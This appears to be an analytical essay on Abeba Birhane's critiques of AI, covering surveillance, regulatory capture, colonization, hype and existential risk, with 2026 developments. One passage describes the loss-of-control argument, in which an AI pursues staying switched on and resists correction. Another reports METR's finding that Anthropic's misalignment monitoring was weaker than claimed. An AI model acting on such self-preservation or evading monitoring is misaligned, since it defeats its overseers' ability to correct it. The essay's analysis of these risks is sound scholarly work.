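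Among papers cited by at least one patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50 per cent for papers from the 1990s to 79 per cent for those from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840, partly because patents were citing more papers overall.

These figures depend heavily on what "surveillance" means. Kalluri and colleagues define it as gathering, extracting or attending to data that can be connected to other people. For the large count, they classed a patent as surveillance if it contained any of 57 words and phrases. The list includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "street" and "recommend". The team read ten patents for each term and discarded misleading terms, such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. Even so, a patent for a car that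 brakes for pedestrians would count as surveillance.

A paper also counted if just one of the patents citing it contained a listed term. If half of all patents contain one, a paper cited by one patent has a 50 per cent chance of counting, and a paper cited by two independent patents has a 75 per cent chance. Some of the rise could therefore come from newer papers being cited by more patents, although older papers have had more time to be cited. Some could also come from patents getting longer. Reporting the share of patents instead of papers would remove the first problem.

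The researchers also read 100 papers and 100 patents themselves, all linked to research from 2010 to 2020. According to *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a press release on Scimex, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people, a category that includes pictures of homes, offices and roads. 71 per cent of the papers and 65 per cent of the patents dealt specifically with human bodies or body parts. Only one paper and one patent were clearly about non-human data alone.

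The wording of some documents obscured this. The text of one paper described classifying objects and never mentioned humans, but tiny print in its first figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among the objects. Trinity College Dublin quoted Birhane as saying that the study had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance", contrary to the general belief that only a small part of the research is harmful.

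That conclusion depends on accepting the broad definition. Kalluri and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the mere possibility of being watched can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. They also found no document that guaranteed the data would stay with the person it described. But the definition covers both a border camera and a car's brakes, so meeting it is not enough to show that a technology is harmful. A patent citation also doesn't show that a funder steered the research, since a camera company can cite work that a student did out of curiosity. The study is good evidence that people are a central subject of computer vision and that companies and governments can use the results.

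### Looking for regulatory capture in the news

Regulatory capture happens when regulators and rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew on expert discussions, earlier research and news reports to sort the ways it can happen into 27 mechanisms.

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings |
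| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials taking industry jobs or owning shares |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through an industry consortium |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Discourse and epistemic influence | 10 | Funding research, playing down risks |

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The two most common categories were "discourse and epistemic influence" and "elusion of law". Forty-nine articles contained a narrative that, in the authors' view, served to justify capture. The most frequent was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15), appeals to the national interest, and competitiveness (12).

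The articles came from two sources. Experts had shared about 100 reports in a private forum because they concerned AI regulation, and the team drew 25 of these at random. The other 75 were Reuters stories, sampled from search results for periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 forum articles but in only about 2 of the 75 from Reuters. How common a mechanism looks therefore depends heavily on who picked the articles, and the total of 249 doesn't show this difference. The search terms also favoured some mechanisms. One of the words that could qualify a headline for inclusion was "antitrust", which would tend to bring in stories about companies accused of breaking the law.

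Two people labelled each article independently. Before any discussion, they had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped labels they could not agree on. For example, one annotator had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the German government. The team decided that coercion required an explicit threat and removed the label. Such discussion can correct oversights and sharpen definitions, but it does not show whether a second team using the same definitions would find the same 249 instances.

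Birhane and colleagues state that the study does not measure how much capture occurs and cannot show whether any mechanism changed a rule. This is a large gap because they adopt the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro's definition, under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt the policies that industry favours. A company that complains about red tape may persuade no one, or it may be right, and the method would record the same narrative in either case. In the lab's summary of the work, Birhane and colleagues are less careful. They describe all 100 articles as coming from the period around the summits and the negotiations, although the team chose only 75 of them that way, and they claim a "significant threat to rule of law" in the heading.

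Better evidence would compare what companies asked for with successive drafts of a law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, has obtained documents of this kind and concluded from them that technology companies weakened safety obligations in European AI rules. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts and arrived at a list of mechanisms that overlaps with Birhane's. News reports may be a poor source because, as Birhane's team itself points out, reporters rely on companies too. The team cites an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which corporate figures were by far the most quoted, and nobody from civil society was among the top 25.

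The taxonomy is still useful as a checklist for investigators because it separates practices that people often group together, such as declaring a meeting with a minister and hiring a minister.

### Africa and the terms of participation

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), Birhane had already argued more broadly that technology companies gain power by offering AI as the solution to social problems, while collecting data and deciding what counts as a problem. She contrasted this with colonial governments, which took control by force. One of her examples is Facebook, which announced in 2016 that it was using satellite images and computer vision to map where people live across much of Africa, and presented this as humanitarian work. Birhane objected that the company had made itself the authority on Africa's population without anyone there asking it to.

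Aid organisations, including the Red Cross, have used the maps to plan vaccination campaigns, so people in the mapped places have benefited. That does not answer her question about who decided. The comparison with colonialism fits the one-sided control better than the harm, since governments can still make their own maps and a free map takes nothing from them. The comparison is closer when a country depends on a service that a foreign company can reprice or withdraw.

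An obvious remedy is to involve the people affected, but in *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and six co-authors warned that companies can use participation to give an appearance of legitimacy to decisions they have already made. They argued that participation shifts power only if people are involved throughout, influence what a system is for as well as how it works, and share in the benefits. Consultation also can't replace democratic government, they wrote. One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that recorded its community's speech to build language tools and refused to hand the recordings to outside companies.

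Most of Birhane's co-authors on that paper worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind. The paper has corporate ties by the measure used in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, but it criticizes how companies behave.

Birhane also criticises her own field. For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), she and her colleagues annotated four years of papers from two leading AI ethics conferences. They found that most papers had good aims but treated the harm to marginalised groups superficially, often without examining a concrete case. In *Towards decolonising computational sciences*, she and the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest argue that computing and cognitive science still carry racist and sexist assumptions from their past. They think recruiting more women and people of colour will not be enough if newcomers are expected to accept those assumptions.

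### Her own part in governance

Birhane has also worked inside the institutions she criticises. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed her to his High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose final report in 2024 proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. Ireland named her to its new AI Advisory Council in January 2024. Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025) reports that she was in an expert group at the September 2025 Vatican meeting with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists who warn that AI could cause human extinction. The group's declaration called for red lines on AI.

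Much of the policy work at Birhane's AI Accountability Lab concerns the EU AI Act. The lab's *Our Work* lists two joint letters it signed in April 2026. One asked the EU to preserve the Act's scope during the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify digital rules, and the other urged the EU's AI Office to set up the Act's Advisory Forum. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to summarize their training data, and the lab scores these summaries for transparency and usefulness. Good summaries would reduce the secrecy that limited Birhane's audits.

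*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), the lab's study of AI companion apps, examines finished products rather than data. These apps offer a simulated friend or partner, and the lab set out to learn how they attract and keep users and whether their methods could lead to emotional dependence. It published a policy brief alongside the study. Inspecting an app can document its tactics, but showing that they make people dependent would require following users over time.

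The lab also has funders, including the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, Luminate, the Bestseller Foundation and the European AI & Society Fund, which awarded it about €200,000. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, backs two of these. If funders' interests shape research, a reader may fairly suspect that foundations concerned about corporate power will support studies that find it. The answer in both cases is to check the work, and Birhane's team made that easier by publishing all its annotations for the 2022 study of values.

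### The AI for Good keynote

In July 2025 Birhane gave a keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, which the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, organises. She wrote in Coda Story that the organisers told her two hours beforehand to change the talk substantially or withdraw. She had sent them an abstract more than a month earlier and her slides a week before the talk. By her account, they had her remove every reference to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and change "genocide" to "war crimes". She went ahead because she thought it better to deliver part of her message than none. Computer Says Maybe's *Abeba Birhane* adds that the organisers also tried to suppress mention of the summit's big technology sponsors. MozFest, Mozilla's annual festival, later invited her to give the full version.

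The two sets of changes suggest different motives. A UN agency has diplomatic reasons to avoid accusing a member state of genocide at its own event, whoever sponsors it. Protecting sponsors from criticism would fit Birhane's argument about money much better, but the account of that pressure comes from her side.

The talk she did give was about whether AI delivers what its promoters claim. Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025) summarises her examples, including companies that sold "AI-powered" products while relying on human workers, and welfare-allocation algorithms that harmed already marginalised people. A slide in Birhane's *AI for Social Good* (2025) cites a 2024 test by Varun Magesh and colleagues of AI tools for legal research. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries, although their vendors had advertised them as avoiding such errors.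 Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about the tools lawyers use now, but it shows why buyers should want tests run independently of the vendor.

She returned to the subject in February 2026, before the AI summit in India, in a contribution to AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact*. She argues that people who claim AI will do good should have to produce evidence. For a public service, that means comparing the system with what staff would have done without it. Amsterdam made this comparison for a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation. Engineers had tested the model for bias and corrected it, but in a live pilot it showed new biases and did no better than the caseworkers, and the city dropped it.

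## AGI, capability claims and existential risk

Birhane was asking AI's promoters for evidence well before the summits. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, she and the computer scientist Deborah Raji published an essay in WIRED about ChatGPT and Galactica, a model for scientific writing whose public demonstration Meta had just taken offline. Mozilla Foundation's *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap* summarises the essay.

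### The progress trap

Enthusiasts had described such models as containing humanity's scientific knowledge, approaching AGI or even resembling consciousness. Birhane and Raji called this hype "not much more than a distraction from the actual harm" the models did. Their main example was Google's search engine, which used an early language model called BERT. Someone who searched for how to handle another person's seizure got instructions to hold that person down and put something in their mouth, which is the opposite of medical advice.

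Birhane and Raji linked the error to a known weakness with the word "not". Allyson Ettinger had asked a model to complete short sentences. It always completed "a robin is…" correctly, but it also gave answers such as "bird" for "a robin is not…", so it always got that one wrong. Birhane and Raji added that negation was one of the few language skills that did not improve as models grew. Models also changed their answers when users misspelled or reworded a question, which made them unsafe for uses such as medical translation.

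The essay's larger complaint was that a model's makers present it as an autonomous marvel when it does well and blame society or the data when it does badly, which hides the engineers' responsibility in both cases. If nobody is at fault, critics look like enemies of progress, which seems to be the trap in the title. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained after Galactica's withdrawal that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it". Birhane and Raji thought companies should document and curate their data before release, but wrote that companies instead left unpaid users, often from the groups the models harmed, to find the faults.

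Birhane has also criticised the industry's faith in scale, focusing on harmful content. "We wanted to test the hypothesis that as you scale up, your problems disappear," she told TIME in 2023, in a profile partly reproduced in Fana's *Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane among the TIME100 Most Influential People* (2023). Her team found that hateful captions became more common in a larger dataset, which is not evidence about whether larger models become more capable.

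The 2022 essay does not mention extinction, which did not become a major public topic until spring 2023. Birhane and Raji worried that exaggerated praise for AI was a distraction. Their criticism can be extended to warnings of extinction, since anyone who fears that AI will overpower humanity must expect it to become very capable. But that extension needs its own evidence, because the expectation can be well founded even if people selling AI share it.

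### Why some researchers fear extinction

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe two ways AI could lead to human extinction, one of which is people using it to make weapons. They cite an experiment in which researchers used a system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. Language models could also give people expert knowledge about pathogens that they would otherwise lack.

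The other way is loss of control. The argument is that developers cannot specify exactly what they want, so a system may pursue something slightly different. Whatever its goal, aims such as acquiring resources and staying switched on will help, since an agent told to finish a project cannot do so after someone turns it off. If AI also becomes good at improving AI, its abilities may soon far exceed ours. If people then noticed the mistake and tried to correct it, the system would have reasons to resist and would be better than they were at planning and persuasion.

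Each step is open to doubt. The argument holds only if trained systems pursue goals consistently enough for these intermediate aims to matter, and if self-improvement does not soon hit limits. Those who take the risk seriously reply that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly, so even a modest probability justifies precautions.

The argument for existential risk does not require a machine to be conscious or to understand language as people do. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy but need not have human-like intentions. Such a tool could still do great damage. So even if Birhane is right that language models lack bodies and have nothing at stake, the case for existential risk could still hold.

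Birhane's emphasis on builders' choices does not refute the argument for existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar objection, that AI is dangerous only because of human failings such as carelessness and greed, so society should work on those failings and need not study AI takeover. They reply that finding out which failings matter may require studying takeover. Birhane would be right to hold a company responsible for choosing to build a system it cannot control, but doing so would not make the system easier to control.

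### What the results of 2026 change

In their 2026 study of regulatory capture, Birhane and colleagues define hype as promoting a technology's capabilities on the basis of speculation, without evidence or conceptual rigour. By that standard, someone who announced in 2022 that AGI was close may have engaged in hype even if they turned out to be right. By the same standard, critics must revise their views in response to new evidence, and there was a great deal of it in 2026.

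On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by not much more than the square root of x. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

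This is the kind of evidence that Birhane asks for, since people with no stake in the product could check the claim completely. It also overturns part of the 2022 essay, in which Birhane and Raji endorsed linguists' concern that models learn the form of English without the abilities that would show real understanding. That concern was a badly wrong guide to what models would be able to do. Their remark about negation now looks wrong too. Mathematical proofs are full of negated statements, and Lean rejects a proof that mishandles one. Lean is not English, but a model with a general inability to handle "not" could hardly have written proofs that Lean accepts.

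The proof doesn't show that scale alone was responsible, because today's systems also differ from Galactica in how developers train them and in the tools they can use.

The Remote Labor Index is a broader test, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, run at high effort. An agent that fails on almost three projects in five does not match people across most cognitive tasks, so saying that AGI has arrived would still be hype. But the success rate rose sixteenfold in 13 months, so "approaching AGI" is a reasonable description of the trend.

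Reliability is where the 2022 essay holds up best. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, building them from ones that some model had answered wrongly. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the question, the average fell to 86 per cent. A small error rate is enough to cause such a drop. For instance, if a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes fall at random, the chance that it gets five tries in a row right is

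0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86.

Most of the wrong answers came from misperceiving images, and the questions were chosen to be hard for models, so the figure overstates how often models make mistakes in ordinary use. But Birhane and Raji had complained about answers that changed when someone reworded the question, and this still sometimes happens with the best models of 2026.

An unreliable system can prove a famous theorem because Lean, a proof checker, rejects the failed attempts. The system can make a thousand bad attempts at a step and needs only one good one. Someone who asks what to do about a seizure gets one answer and has nothing to check it with. Birhane's examples of harm mostly come from situations like this, and we can infer little about them from progress in mathematics. Her objections to undocumented data, and to companies that disclaim responsibility for their products, apply even if the products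 work well, and matter more if they work well enough for everyone to use them.

She and her colleagues still overstate the case in one respect. In the capture study, they describe AI as a technology that "cannot be reliably tested" because its outputs vary at random. Repeated trials like Google's measure that variation. It is much harder to know whether test results will hold in a hospital or a welfare office.

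The proof shows what Claude can do, but philosophers will go on disagreeing about whether Claude understood any of it. Freire and colleagues point out that better performance can strengthen an old illusion, in which people credit a program with a mind because its replies are fluent.

### Testing the distraction argument

Many critics of AI companies have argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from a Nature editorial, a philosopher's blog and reported remarks by other critics. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

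- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public debate towards the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist.

If it does these things, the argument runs, it distracts from the harm AI does now.

They found little evidence that it does. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in the year after ChatGPT appeared, but ChatGPT's success is enough to explain both the investment and the alarm. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk.

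Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and most of the political examples are American. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that Britain's 2023 AI summit emphasised existential risk, and compare it to climate summits, which prioritise global warming over local problems such as air pollution. Their most interesting concession concerns work like Birhane's. Someone worried about present harms may want to clean bias and toxic material out of training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing to reduce the danger, so the two priorities would conflict if they competed for the same money.

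In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI causes now. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

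That is strong evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which frightening people about the future makes them forget present problems, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can call both problems very serious without choosing between them, but a regulator has limited staff and a foundation has a fixed budget. To find out whether concern about extinction leads these institutions to do less about discrimination, researchers would have to track their agendas and grants over several years.

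The available figures do not suggest that funding collapsed. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, a few months after the best-known warnings of extinction. Several foundations have since backed Birhane's own lab. Nobody knows what these organisations would have received without the warnings, so the figures rule out only the most extreme crowding out.

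None of this tests Birhane and Raji's own claim that hype about capabilities hides the people responsible for failures. Researchers could test it by showing participants the same harmful error, describing the model to some as an autonomous intelligence and to others as a company's product, and asking who should be held responsible.

### Who gains from the warnings

Critics also suspect that talk of extinction helps the industry by advertising the power of its product and presenting the people who build AI as the only ones who can control it. According to the Nature editorial that Swoboda and colleagues discuss, such talk encourages nations to race one another.

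Birhane's capture study offers a partial check. Existential risk was not among the 11 recurring narratives it identified. These ranged from common arguments about innovation, red tape and the national interest to rarer claims that lawmakers misunderstand technology or that companies can regulate themselves. About a third of the Reuters articles came from the months around Britain's 2023 summit, when existential risk was unusually prominent in the news, so there was ample opportunity to find it in the sample.

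Existential risk is absent because the annotators were looking for arguments that excuse companies from regulation, and people who warn of extinction usually want more regulation. The study also lists "ethics washing" as a mechanism of capture, in which a company poses as a guardian of safety or ethics without taking meaningful action. A chief executive who warned of extinction and then lobbied against a safety law would fit that description. So the count shows that existential risk was not one of the industry's usual arguments against regulation in these articles, but it doesn't rule out companies profiting from the idea. Warnings of extinction may also strengthen the national-interest narrative, because a government that expects superintelligence to be decisive has a reason to want it first.

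Outsiders can also use concern about existential risk against a company. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

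Like Birhane's audits, the review reported faults that an owner would rather not publicize. It gave Anthropic's critics better arguments than they had before, which weakens the general claim that talk of existential risk serves industry. METR's position is harder to check than Birhane's audits of open datasets, because the public cannot see the examples that changed METR's view. METR's reassurance also may not last. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, each improvement of the kind seen in 2026 makes them less safe.

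### The Vatican appeal

In September 2025 Birhane helped write a document that treats superintelligence as a serious issue. A copy headed *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) names her among 18 drafters, along with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. One of the 11 principles in the version published as *Fraternity in the age of AI* would forbid developing superintelligence until there is clear public consent and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable.

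Most of the appeal would fit easily into Birhane's other work. It opens with the harm AI already does, including widening inequality and concentrated power. The drafters oppose monopolies, mass surveillance and environmental damage, and they ask scientists and companies to listen to data workers. They also want the public to be more aware of AI's limitations and dangers. Trinity College Dublin's announcement quoted Birhane calling the appeal "an important move" towards a future of dignity and justice. In that statement she spoke of governments and technology companies using AI for genocide and mass surveillance, and did not mention superintelligence.

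The superintelligence clause is compatible with doubting that anyone will build such a thing soon. If superintelligence is impossible, banning it does no harm, and if companies are spending vast sums on attempting it, a critic of those companies has reason to object whether or not they succeed. The clause also requires public consent, which takes the decision away from the people selling the technology. It is harder to reconcile with the stronger view that talk of superintelligence is merely a distraction, because the drafters describe companies as funding technologies "with the potential to surpass human intelligence". Readers can't tell from a jointly written text how much weight each drafter gives to each sentence, but this one shows that a single document can address both present harms and superintelligence.

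According to Swoboda and colleagues, the clause acts at the right time, since they doubt that people could rely on switching off a superintelligence once it existed. But its wording would be difficult to apply. Hinton and LeCun disagree so deeply about the danger that requiring consensus could amount to a permanent ban. Officials would also have to decide what counts as superintelligence when a model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but still fail at most freelance projects.

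To judge such cooperation, we can use the four ways that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, say AI ethics and AI safety can deal with each other: try to discredit one another, refuse to engage, coexist in separate compartments, or attempt "critical bridging", in which they state their disagreements openly and work together on shared problems. The appeal has elements of the last two. Its list of eleven principles lets everyone find their own concern without arguing about priorities, which is typical of coexistence. The shared demand for a binding treaty, independent testing and an oversight body with enforcement powers goes further, towards critical bridging.

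Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for shared problems by comparing the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 papers on AI safety. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, and safety papers more with risks from future capabilities. Both addressed transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But a shared term can have different meanings, since "transparency" may mean publishing a dataset in one abstract and reading a model's internal states in another.

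Both camps face the problem of getting access for outside inspectors. Birhane could audit LAION's datasets only because they were public, and METR could question Anthropic's monitoring because the company let it see examples that others could not. Both camps would benefit from a rule that gave qualified outsiders access to a company's data, models and incident records whether or not the company agreed.
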